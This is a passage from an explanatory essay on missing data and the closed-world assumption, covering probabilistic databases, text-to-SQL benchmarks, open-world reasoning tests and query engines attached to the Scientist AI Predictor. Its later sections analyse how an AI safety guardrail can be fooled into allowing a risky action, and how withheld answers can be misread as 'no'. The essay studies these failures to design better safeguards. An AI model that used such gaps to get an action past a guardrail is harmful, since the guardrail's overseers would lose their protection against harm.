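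A computer can approximate the answer by going down the list until the remaining probabilities are negligible. After ten compounds, the remaining probabilities add up to about 0.0001, so ignoring them changes the probability of any query by at most that much. However, no algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the true probability, even for a simple question such as whether anything has a certain property. An approximate answer of zero may therefore mean that the true probability is small but positive.

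Choosing the series is difficult because infinitely many independent facts cannot all have the same positive probability. Compound number 40 therefore gets a far smaller probability than compound number 1 merely because of its place in the numbering. For a missing first name, Grohe and Lindner suggest using the frequencies of known names and leaving a small probability for all other strings, with longer strings getting less. This is sensible for names, but it is hard to think of a defensible order for unknown chemicals.

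More recent work does not require a probability for each fact. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) lets the user state general limits, such as "if a compound is toxic to the liver, the probability that it is toxic to the heart is at least 75%". The rule applies to every compound, including ones without a name in the database. If compound C has at least a 40% chance of being toxic to the liver, then it has at least a 30% chance of being toxic to the heart.

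To prove such a bound, their method adds the opposite claim to the knowledge base and searches for an algebraic contradiction. Limiting the complexity of the formulas lets the search run in polynomial time, even with infinitely many things, but the limited search may miss the tightest bound. The method doesn't assume that facts are independent, and if nothing in the knowledge base bears on a fact, its probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

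### A null that stays null in every world

Working systems are more conservative. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes an extension to PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, that tracks which stored rows contribute to each answer and can compute the answer's probability from the probabilities of those rows. According to ProvSQL's documentation page *NULL Values*, the system treats a null as still null in every possible world, rather than letting it range over possible values. If a condition evaluates to unknown, the row is not an answer, which amounts to a probability of zero.

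Suppose the company loads the original register into ProvSQL and gives A's toxic result a probability of 0.9. The chemist again uses NOT EXISTS to ask which compounds have no toxic result. Under the documented rules, the probabilities are:

| compound | probability of being an answer | reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | its toxic result may be wrong |
| B | 1 | its result is "non-toxic" |
| C | 1 | it has no row in Test |
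| D | 1 | its null does not match "toxic" in any world |

The system handles A's uncertainty correctly, but it treats D, whose result is missing, like B. As in ordinary SQL, WHERE excludes D from both the toxic results and the others, here by giving it a probability of zero.

ProvSQL also reproduces the differences between SQL's forms of negation. Suppose the list of toxic samples certainly contains A and has a 0.5 probability of containing a row for the sample that lost its label. With NOT IN, B is an answer only in the worlds without that row, so it gets a probability of 0.5. With NOT EXISTS, it gets 1. The probability that B is absent from the list depends on how likely the unlabelled sample is to be B, which neither figure reflects.

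The choice is reasonable for an extension to existing databases, since users expect the same answers as before, now with probabilities. However, ProvSQL's probabilities are correct given how SQL interprets the data, but they may not be correct about the world. To include the doubt about D, the company has to record it as something other than a null. For example, it could replace the null with "toxic" and give the row a probability of 0.56, the figure from the earlier case in which toxic results go missing more often. The NOT EXISTS query would then return D with a probability of 0.44.

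If nobody has set a probability for a stored row, ProvSQL treats the row as certain, because in most databases only a few tables are uncertain. If a clerk enters a doubtful toxic result for C and forgets to set its probability, the probability of "C has a toxic result" rises from 0 to 1.

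## How language models handle missing data in queries

The chemist has written every query so far by hand, but many people type a question in English and have a language model turn it into SQL, a task known as text-to-SQL. The resulting query has to treat nulls and missing rows in some way, and the question usually doesn't specify how. "Which compounds are not toxic?" could become a query that returns only B or one that returns B, C and D, and a user who sees only the list of names cannot tell which query was run.

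### Why a test on one database misses null errors

Researchers usually grade text-to-SQL systems by the results of their queries. For each question, the grader runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on the same database, and marks the model correct if both return the same rows. BIRD, a widely used benchmark with questions about healthcare, education, sport and other fields, uses one fixed database for each question.

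Two queries can agree on that database and differ on another. Suppose the Test table contains only A and B because nobody has entered D yet. The first query below is the reference, and the second is the model's:

`SELECT compound FROM Test WHERE result <> 'toxic'`

`SELECT compound FROM Test WHERE compound NOT IN (SELECT compound FROM Test WHERE result = 'toxic')`

Both queries return B, so the model is marked correct. Once a clerk adds D with an empty result, the first query still returns B, but the second returns B and D. *VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about accounts with no matching payment, where NOT IN and NOT EXISTS return the same accounts until one payment has a null account number.

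*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked queries for a different kind of error, failure to follow a business definition such as which month a refund belongs to. It found 144 cases, but in 63 of them the query still gave the right figure on the current data by coincidence.

A stricter test is to search for a database on which the two queries differ. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, present a tool that does this in four steps:

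1. It treats the contents of the tables as unknowns, starting with at most one row per table.
2. It translates both queries into logical constraints and adds the constraint that their results differ.
3. A solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the tool allows one more row per table and tries again, up to five.
4. If the solver finds a database, the tool runs both queries on it in SQLite, a common database system, to confirm the difference.

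One row is enough to show how the two queries above differ. If Test contains only D with a null result, the first query returns nothing and the second returns D.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to the queries that ten systems generated for 1,533 BIRD questions. They report that measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points, although their results table gives a range of 10.2 to 14.3. The leading system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and its rank fell from first to fourth.

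Faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions account for part of that drop, because a difference between two queries doesn't show which one is wrong. In a sample of 50 differences for the leading system, the reference query was faulty in more than half, the model's query was the main problem in 26%, and an ambiguous question was the main problem in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the original test but differed from the reference under SpotIt, and the reference was wrong on 31 of those questions.

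It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from nulls. The confirmed examples in the paper's appendices all involve mistakes that don't depend on nulls, such as a date range that includes a day it should exclude. In another example, the view counts of all the posts are null, but the difference in results disappeared when the researchers ran the queries in SQLite. SpotIt is designed to ignore databases on which one query returns nothing and the other returns a null, so it misses some cases where a query confuses a missing row with a missing value.

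Comparing two queries cannot reveal an error that both contain. One BIRD question about collectible cards includes a hint that a null in the "side" column means the card does not have multiple faces. The reference query and the model's query both follow this hint. If someone had forgotten to fill in that column for a card with two faces, both queries would treat the card as having only one face.

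### Queries that run but return zeros or nulls

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, stored the same artificial social-media data in ten different arrangements of tables. They put the same 15 questions to four models for each arrangement. The answers should have been the same every time, but for an average pair of arrangements Gemini 3 gave matching answers to 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 68%, ChatGPT 5 to 44% and DeepSeek to 34%. Several of the mismatches involved absent data:

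- One question asked how many clips came from each live stream. In one arrangement, Claude counted the rows of a table that links clips to streams. Streams without clips have no row in that table, so they vanished from the answer. In another arrangement, its query started from the full list of streams and gave them a count of zero.
- Another question asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams. One arrangement keeps live streams in the same table as other live content, which has no host. Gemini's query grouped all the rows without a host together, and a null came top with 2,000 streams.
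- Some queries looked for a value such as "clip" when the data contained "Clip". These queries ran without an error message and returned only zeros, nulls or nothing at all.

Most users would notice a null at the top of a ranking, but a zero caused by a capital letter is harder to spot because it looks the same as a true zero.

### When a system tries to repair an empty result

To catch such mistakes, many text-to-SQL systems run the query, inspect the result and try again if it looks wrong. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, two earlier systems, RSL-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, repeat this until they get a non-empty result or run out of retries. MCI-SQL gives the model different instructions for different results:

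| Result of the query | Suspected cause | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A null | Wrong column or faulty reasoning | Try another line of reasoning, and don't filter out nulls unless the question asks for it |
| Nothing, or a count of zero | Filters that are too strict, or a wrong join | Check how the data are written, allow looser text matches, and check the joins |

The instructions for empty results can help the model correct a query, such as a search for charter number "40" that finds nothing because the database stores the number as "0040". On BIRD, the repair step raised the accuracy of a single generated query from 69.4% to 71.1%.

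The instructions for nulls are there because models tend to add IS NOT NULL to get a usable result, as Wang and colleagues observed. In the version of the register with years, the most recent liver test is D's from 2023, which has no result. If the chemist asks for the result of the most recent liver test, a query with that filter skips D and returns B's "non-toxic" from 2022. The chemist would have no reason to suspect that this result came from an earlier test.

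MCI-SQL forbids this shortcut but still treats the null as a sign of a bad query, and tells the model to change its answer "to return valid results". In D's case the null is correct. A count of zero can be correct too, for instance if the register contains no toxic heart tests. Each retry could then replace a correct result with a wrong one from another column. The overall BIRD score doesn't show how often this happens.

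Leaving nulls in can also produce a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues list one such error, for the question "Which country is the oldest driver from?" The model's query sorts the drivers by date of birth and takes the first. SQLite puts nulls first, so if any date is missing, the query returns the country of a driver with no recorded date of birth. The reference query adds IS NOT NULL and returns the country of the oldest driver with a recorded date. That is more sensible, but a driver without a date could be older, and neither result shows that dates are missing.

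A repair loop could look for the cause before changing the query. If "40" is missing from the column but "0040" is there, the filter needs correcting. If the system finds the right row but its cell is empty, it should report that the value is missing. Similarly, the query checker that Zhu and colleagues built records a timeout or an unsupported output as a failure instead of converting it to zero, and it can return "inconclusive".

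Some null errors produce an ordinary-looking number, so they don't trigger a repair loop. VeriPIE includes a check for one such error. If the question explicitly gives the formula SUM(x)/COUNT(*), the check flags any query that uses AVG(x) instead, because AVG leaves nulls out of the denominator. For the register's cell-death figures, SUM(x)/COUNT(*) gives about 27 and AVG(x) gives 40. The check enforces the formula in the question, but that formula may not suit the data, since it counts D's missing value as zero.

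### "False" and "unknown" in reasoning tests

Language models also answer questions directly from facts and rules in a text, without writing a query. Benchmarks for this skill need a convention for statements that the text doesn't settle. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that ProofWriter, an early example, has two sets of labels, one that marks unstated facts false and one that marks them unknown. In the second set, "false" requires a proof of the negation, so if "C is toxic" is unknown, "C is not toxic" must be unknown too. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) points out that language models can break this rule when asked about the two statements separately.

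*Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (2026) builds the distinction between unknown and false into the model. For each possible fact, the model has one number for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. If both are near zero, the fact is unknown, and if both are high, the evidence is contradictory. This resembles strong negation in a logic program.

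The correct answer depends on the convention for missing data, so a fair test has to state that convention. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) presents the same facts, rule and question under each of three conventions (open-world, closed-world and locally closed), so that only the convention can change the correct answer.

Other tests allow only the closed reading. A prompt in *PrologMCP* (2026) tells models to treat anything they cannot derive as false and to answer only "true" or "false". It also has an unusual rule for "not" inside a condition: "not X" holds if X is not stated at the start, even if X can be derived. Suppose the register states that C turns into A in the body, so toxic(C) follows from a rule. A model that obeys the prompt would conclude that C is toxic, and also that C is safe, because the register does not state toxic(C) directly.

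Zheng and colleagues measured how often models confuse "false" with "unknown". Their program generates logic problems, a language model puts them into English, and a theorem prover checks that the answer is still the same. The benchmark has 2,880 problems, divided equally between the three labels. The table gives the main errors, as percentages of the problems with each correct label:

| Model | Unknown, answered "false" | Unknown, answered "true" | False, answered "unknown" |
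|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 10.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.7 |

The best two models almost never answered "false" when the right answer was "unknown", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so about one time in seven. These figures may not describe the newer models released since. In half of the method's constructions, the premises establish that at least one of several things is true and the question is about one of them, as with the toxic mixture of C and D. These problems differ from the case of compound C in the original register, where there is no evidence about C at all.

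Some errors came from outside knowledge. In one problem, the premises include the false statement that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises don't settle this, but DeepSeek answered "true" because it used the outside fact that Mersenne numbers are odd.

The score on unknown problems is not enough by itself. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 92% of them right, but it also answered "unknown" to most of the false ones. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding* separates cases where the premises leave the answer open from those where the model answers "unknown" because it is unsure or failed to find the proof. The wording of the prompt may also affect how often a model answers "unknown". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this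 by adding "Unknown" to the list of options, replacing it with "Indeterminate", and labelling the options with letters.

When checking claims, the closed-world reading can be the cautious one. *When Verification Fails* (2026) defines a closed-world checker as one that accepts a claim only if there is evidence for every part of it, and an open-world checker as one that rejects a claim only if something contradicts it. If someone claims that B is harmless to the liver and the heart, and the register has only a liver result, the closed-world checker rejects the claim and the open-world checker accepts it. The paper tested models on claims that can't be judged by their most prominent part alone, and models of various families and sizes accepted too many.

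### Noticing that something is missing

A model has to notice a gap before it can report it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. When the researchers added lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. All of these models date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

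Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss removed lines because the attention mechanism, which looks up relevant pieces of the input, has nothing to look up where a line is gone. Putting a marker such as "missing line" at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The marker makes a gap visible, as the null does in D's row. Without it, the gap would be like C's missing row.

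The marker doesn't help when nobody knows where the gaps are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point about language models that check AI-written clinical notes. In one part of the study, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses survived a further verification step, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions did. An automatic search for better instructions produced a prompt that has the model check, one by one, whether each item is present. Like the chemist's comparison of Test with Compound, this works only for items on the list.

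### Answers that disclose a gap

None of the text-to-SQL benchmarks in this section scores whether an answer shows that data were missing, and their grading can penalise answers that do. BIRD compares the rows that the model's query returns with those that a reference query returns. If the reference query returns only the names of compounds, a query that also returns the result column counts as wrong, even though the chemist could see D's blank there. MCI-SQL has a separate step to remove columns that the user did not request. Kanchinadam and colleagues told their models to return as few columns as possible, because the answers were otherwise too different to compare.

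Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model the number of nulls in each column. On a smaller version of BIRD, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65%. The drop may be due to chance, but the scoring gave no credit for reporting these counts to the user.

Reasoning benchmarks give credit for answering "unknown", but they supply all the premises in a short text and state which answers are allowed. A test closer to the chemist's situation would give a model access to the register and ask "Which compounds are not toxic?" without mentioning missing data. To get full marks, the model would have to name B and add that D's result is missing and that the register has no test for C.

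## Formal queries put to an AI world model

The queries so far have run on data recorded in a table or a text. An AI world model computes a probability when someone enters a statement, rather than searching rows, so it can give an answer about compound C even if no record mentions C. But a query engine placed between the user and the model can reintroduce the closed-world assumption.

### What Scientist AI and the Predictor return

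Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.3 gives C a 60% chance of being toxic, and a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives it a 3% chance. The inference machine would return 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 20%.

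Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the design. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical framework for one component, the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines the Predictor as taking a statement and a context and returning the probability that the statement is true.

Its training data separate observations from claims. If a supplier writes that C is harmless, the data record only that the supplier wrote this. Whether C is harmless becomes an unobserved variable (the paper's example is "compound C has property P"), and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence, including how reliable the supplier is. A statement that nobody has recorded is therefore uncertain, as under the open-world assumption.

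Neither paper proposes closed-world evaluation or reports results from a trained system. But users will want lists, counts and comparisons as well as single probabilities, and a query engine is the obvious tool for producing them. There are at least three ways to attach one to a world model, all hypothetical. The errors in these designs follow from arithmetic and the papers' definitions, not from experiments.

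### Saving the likely statements in a table

The simplest way to run formal queries on an AI world model is to save every statement the model rates as likely, then query the resulting table with SQL or with Datalog, a rule language for databases related to Prolog.

Suppose the company wants to heat a batch of compounds in a new reactor. The model considers 20 possible hazards, such as toxic vapour or a burst seal, and gives each a probability of 0.1. A program saves the statements with a probability above 0.5. None of the hazards qualifies, so the Hazard table is empty. An engineer then asks whether the table has no rows:

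`SELECT NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM Hazard)`

The result is true, which the engineer reads as "no hazard exists". The model's own probabilities don't support that. What they do support depends on how the hazards are related:

| Relation between the 20 hazards | At least one hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All of them occur together or not at all | 10% | 90% |
| They are independent | 88% | 12% |
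| Exactly two of them always occur | 100% | 0% |

In each row, every hazard has a probability of 0.1. The figure for independent hazards is 1 − 0.9²⁰. Even in the most favourable case, the answer "no hazard" has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the query returns it without indicating any uncertainty.

A lower threshold helps only if it is based on the number of hazards. With 20 hazards, the program would have to save every hazard with a probability above 5% / 20 = 0.25% to ensure that an empty table leaves at most a 5% chance of some hazard, however the hazards are related. That table would be useless for answering "Which hazards exist?", because it would list a hazard with a 0.3% probability as a fact.

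The level of detail also affects what gets saved. The program saves a leak with a probability of 0.6, but if the model instead lists ten places where the leak could be, each with a probability of 0.06, the program saves none of them.

The Predictor paper defines a cautious way to turn probabilities into labels. A statement counts as true if its probability is close enough to 1, false if close enough to 0, and unknown otherwise. With cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05, all 20 hazards are labelled unknown. If the program saves these labels and the engine applies Kleene's three-valued logic, "no hazard exists" is correctly evaluated as unknown too.

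But suppose each hazard has a probability of 0.04. All 20 are now labelled false, and the engine returns "no hazard", although the chance of at least one is 56% if the hazards are independent. The table is complete this time, so the error comes from rounding each probability before combining them. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one has to win. So besides keeping "unknown" separate from "false", the system has to combine the probabilities first and apply the cut-offs to the result.

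### Running the query on sampled theories

The engine could instead draw a sample of theories from the world model, run the query on each one, and count how often the answer is yes. This accounts for how hazards are related, because a single theory can include a shared cause for two of them.

However, each sample in the Scientist AI design describes only a piece of a causal model. A theory about the chemistry of the reactor need not mention the seal. Suppose the engine draws 100 theories and asks each whether the seal will burst:

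| What the theory contains | Number of theories |
|---|---|
| The seal bursts | 10 |
| The seal holds | 10 |
| Nothing about the seal | 80 |

An engine that treats each theory as a complete database counts the 80 theories that don't mention the seal as "does not burst" and reports a 10% probability that it bursts. Leaving those theories out gives 50%, which isn't reliable either, because the remaining theories may mention the seal because it matters in them. Without further information, the probability could be anything from 10% to 90%.

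The Scientist AI paper avoids this by summing over the possibilities that a theory or question leaves open. In its example, the question is whether it has rained, given that the grass is wet. A correct answer has to allow for somebody having turned on a sprinkler, even though neither the question nor the answer mentions one. In the seal example, the inference machine would estimate how likely the seal is to burst under each of the 80 theories. If those estimates average 30%, the overall probability is (10 + 0.3 × 80) / 100 = 34%.

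Whole theories can also be absent from the sample. If theories in which the reactor explodes have a total weight of 1%, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them. A larger sample reduces that risk, but the sampler may also have missed such theories during training. The paper compares training it to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where you can't be sure you have found every peak however far you walk. It suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least doesn't miss any that people have already proposed.

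### Scoring one fact at a time

A third kind of engine splits the query into single facts, gets the probability of each from the model, and combines the results. For "no hazard exists", it multiplies the probabilities that each hazard on a list does not occur.

Here the model scores every fact on the list, so no listed hazard becomes false by default. The closed-world step is in the list itself, because a hazard that isn't on it has no effect on the result, just as compound E could not appear in any answer from the register. Suppose the 20 listed hazards are independent and each has a probability of 0.001. The engine reports a 98% chance of no hazard. If there is also a 15% chance of some hazard that nobody listed, the true chance of no hazard is about 83%. The engine could get an estimate of that 15% from the model by adding "some hazard not on this list" as a final item, though the probability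 of such a vague statement will be harder to estimate than that of a burst seal.

Multiplying the separate probabilities also assumes that the hazards are independent. The engine can avoid this assumption by asking for conditional probabilities:

P(no hazard) = P(not h₁) × P(not h₂, given not h₁) × P(not h₃, given not h₁ and not h₂) × …

If the hazards are independent, all 20 factors are 0.9 and the product is 12%. If they all occur together or not at all, the first factor is 0.9 and the rest are 1, so the product is 90%. The Predictor is suited to this calculation because its queries pair a short statement with a context that can contain many conditions joined by "and". The Scientist AI paper gives the same rule for chains of arguments, where each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps are true.

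The drawback is that small errors compound. If the model puts each of 20 conditional probabilities at 0.92 instead of 0.9, their product rises from 12% to 19%.

### How a false "no hazard" gets past a guardrail

One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the company's threshold is 5%, an agent proposes to start the reactor, and any one of the 20 independent hazards would cause harm. If the guardrail queries the model directly, it gets a probability of harm of about 88% and blocks the action.

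If the guardrail queries the Hazard table and uses the answer as its risk estimate, the estimate is zero, which is below any threshold. A less obvious failure occurs if the guardrail treats the answer as a premise and queries the model for the probability of harm given that no hazard exists. A good model might return 1%, which is correct under that premise. The guardrail then allows the action because 1% is below the 5% threshold. The error comes from the premise, even though the model and the threshold worked as intended.

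The Predictor's data format leaves room for this mistake. It lets measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed computations enter the data as facts, while most other sources enter as claims. A query is an executed computation, so its output can enter as a fact. That fact is only that a certain query on a certain table returned true, but someone could carelessly record it as the fact that there is no hazard.

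Two precautions in the Scientist AI paper would not reliably prevent this error. The paper suggests a stricter threshold when the confidence interval around a risk estimate is wide, but an answer from the Hazard table has no interval. It also suggests rejecting questions with a nearly impossible premise, since a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. This check would catch the premise "no hazard exists" if there were 200 independent hazards, because its probability would be below one in a billion, but not if there were 20, because its probability would be 12%. A much stricter guardrail could accept a query engine's conclusion as a premise only if the model assigns it a probability close to 1.

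Checking hazards separately is no safer. Each of the 20 hazards, at 10%, passes a 15% threshold. The Predictor paper discusses a similar problem over time, in which many individually acceptable releases could add up to serious harm. It makes the total risk a separate condition for safety and mentions dividing a total risk budget among the releases. Dividing the company's 5% among the 20 hazards would allow each 0.25%. Each hazard's 10% exceeds that, so the reactor would stay off.

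### Asking for the probability of the whole statement

A defender of the Predictor can reply that none of this is necessary, because one can ask it directly for the probability that no hazard exists. The model then does the combining, so there is no table with missing entries and no closed-world step. The Predictor's query language, which contains every statement that can be built with "not" and "and", allows this. This is the best way to ask, and it removes the error in all three kinds of engine. But the quality of the answer still depends on three things that the query cannot guarantee.

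For probabilities to be consistent, those of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and "no hazard" cannot be more likely than "no toxic vapour". The ideal that the Predictor approximates meets these conditions exactly. Training is supposed to penalise inconsistencies, but according to the paper, a trained Predictor will never be perfectly consistent.

Tests on today's language models, which lack this training, show where problems are likely. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a machine that might have any of three faults. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of each possible cause and of the event given that cause. Combining those estimates should match the direct estimate.

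The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct and combined answers. The gaps were largest for claims that were true only if several linked parts were all true, when the evidence was described in words instead of numbers. On these, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 in log-odds, which is the difference between 50% and 69%. On fault diagnosis, also described in words, its gap was 0.11.

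"No hazard exists" is one of the difficult claims, with 20 parts. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give such claims a higher probability when asked directly than their parts implied, and a model with that tendency would overrate safety. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them a lower probability than their parts implied.

Forecasting tests have also found inconsistent answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of forecasts so inconsistent that someone could bet against them and profit whatever happened. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. On 48 of them, the guaranteed profit was at least 0.1% of the stake, and on six it was at least 1%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes such conflicts to asking about each event separately. It warns that adjusting the numbers just to make them agree can improve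 one forecast but make another worse, and proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast instead.

These inconsistencies can warn of errors. In Potash's test, a model's direct answer tended to be less accurate when the gap between its two answers was larger. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less. This is partly because two different answers can't both be right. A guardrail could therefore query "no hazard" both directly and through the individual hazards, and use the riskier answer if they disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both answers could contain the same error.

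A query that uses "no" or "all" needs a stated range. "No hazard exists" could refer to the 20 hazards on the list, anything that could injure someone, or anything that could damage the reactor, and it doesn't specify a time period. The Predictor's formal language has no words for "all" or "some", so a user can either join 20 negated statements with "and", which covers only the listed hazards, or enter the English sentence as a single statement. The framework has no built-in rule connecting the English sentence to the individual hazards, so the Predictor has to learn the connection from data.

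When a sentence is ambiguous, the Predictor is supposed to spread its probability over the plausible readings. Suppose it gives 60% weight to the reading "none of the listed hazards", which has a probability of 0.9, and 40% weight to "nothing that could injure anyone", which has a probability of 0.5. It returns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is not the probability of either reading. The Scientist AI paper proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if it is dangerous under even one sufficiently plausible reading, which requires the separate probabilities rather than their average.

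The model itself may have learned the closed-world assumption, treating whatever its training data omits as false. The Predictor's formal framework avoids this by treating every observation as a statement that turned out to be true, including negative results such as "the test on B found no toxicity". The framework also has variables for which statement was selected for each record, so in principle the Predictor can learn that people leave out the obvious or that companies withhold bad results.

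A practical system also needs examples of false statements, or it could learn to call everything true. Developers of models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs often create these examples by labelling random unrecorded facts false. If the developers of a Predictor did this, it might learn that untested compounds are harmless, and asking for the whole statement would not help. The same could happen with the artificial examples used to train Scientist AI's inference machine. These come from the world model's partial theories, and a programmer who filled the unstated variables with zeros would repeat the mistake in the Tox21 data. Neither paper suggests doing this, but a user who sees only the final probability cannot rule it out.

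To test whether a model treats "not recorded" as "false", one could leave some statements known to be true and some known to be false out of the training data, then check whether the model gives the true ones systematically low probabilities. The omitted statements would have to resemble those that are actually missing from the data.

The Predictor paper's main accuracy result doesn't settle these matters. It concerns queries on which the Predictor is confident but the ideal probability doesn't justify that confidence. Under the paper's assumptions, as training continues, these shrink towards zero as a share of the queries people actually enter. A rare type of query can still get an overconfident answer, and a query engine that generates statements with 20 negations may produce types that hardly anyone would enter by hand.

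### "No prediction" does not mean "unknown"

The Predictor always returns a number, but the system around it replaces that number with the symbol "noprediction" if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The symbol therefore doesn't indicate ignorance. The system may withhold an answer of 0.99 because it would help a poisoner, and it can still release an answer of 0.5 about an obscure compound.

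A query engine that stores "noprediction" as a null would give dangerously wrong results. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to compound F being extremely toxic, and the system withholds the answer. F then has a blank in the result column, as D does, so the NOT EXISTS query returns it among the compounds with no toxic result. The values are missing not at random, because the system withholds answers about the worst compounds, so the most dangerous compounds are the ones wrongly listed.

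The paper stores the symbol as a separate bit beside the number, and a later user could lose that bit as easily as the mask for the Tox21 data. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a system of this kind may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A query engine that turns withheld answers into "no" would make the system lie, even if the Predictor itself did not.

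The engine should therefore return "withheld" as a separate result from "unknown". However, a user who sees "withheld" next to F can guess why. Withholding the answers for a whole class of compounds, including harmless ones, would make the reason harder to guess.

### Safeguards for a query engine

**Returning intervals.** If the engine has only each hazard's probability, it can return the range of answers consistent with those probabilities, as open probabilistic databases do for facts they don't list. For 20 hazards at 0.1 each, the chance of at least one is between 10% and 100%. The whole range is above the 5% threshold, so the guardrail blocks the reactor. For 20 hazards at 0.002 each, the range is 0.2% to 4%, so the guardrail can allow the reactor however the hazards are related.

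The estimates may also be wrong. If each could be too low by 0.001, the upper end rises to 6% and the reactor stays off. The Predictor paper similarly requires a margin for error before anyone relies on a probability being inside a given range. Intervals are the most useful safeguard for a guardrail, because a guardrail needs the upper end. They still depend on the list of hazards, and with hundreds of minor hazards the upper end will be near 100% even if the real risk is small.

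**Demanding a completeness statement.** The engine could refuse to evaluate "not" on a relation unless someone has declared it complete. The company can declare its stock list complete, but not the Hazard table, because the program omits every hazard below 0.5 by design. It can truthfully declare only that the table contains every hazard to which the model gives a probability above 0.5. An empty table then means that the model gives no single hazard a probability above 0.5, which is much less reassuring than "there are no hazards".

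For most questions about the outside world, this safeguard amounts to a refusal. That is appropriate before an irreversible action, but users who get a refusal every time will look for a way to switch the safeguard off.

**Reporting "not known" separately from "known not".** The engine could return three lists: hazards to which the model gives a probability near 1, hazards to which it gives a probability near 0, and the rest. This would take little extra work and would have put all 20 hazards on the third list. It works only if the engine also applies the cut-offs to the whole statement. As the example with probabilities of 0.04 showed, each of 20 hazards can be "known not" to occur even when the probability that at least one occurs is too high to rule out.

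**Scoring evidence for and against.** A single probability can hide how much evidence there is. The model might give C a 20% chance of being toxic because one compound in five is toxic, or because several good tests of C disagree. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, propose a logic in which a language model supplies two values for each basic fact. One prompt asks it to verify the statement, and another asks it to refute the statement:

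| Verified | Refuted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| no | no | the model lacks the knowledge to decide |
| yes | yes | the model's knowledge is contradictory |

Either value can also be "undefined" when the language model gives no usable reply. Negating a statement swaps its two values. If "C is toxic" is neither verified nor refuted, then neither is "C is not toxic", so negation never turns a lack of evidence into a "no".

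Allen and colleagues proved that the logic's proof method works as well with values from a language model as with ordinary ones. The proof doesn't guarantee that the language model's facts are correct. The researchers have not built a complete reasoning system, but they tested the verdicts on single claims, using two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers. The larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.70 on one set and 0.74 on the other, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when given a single true-or-false prompt.

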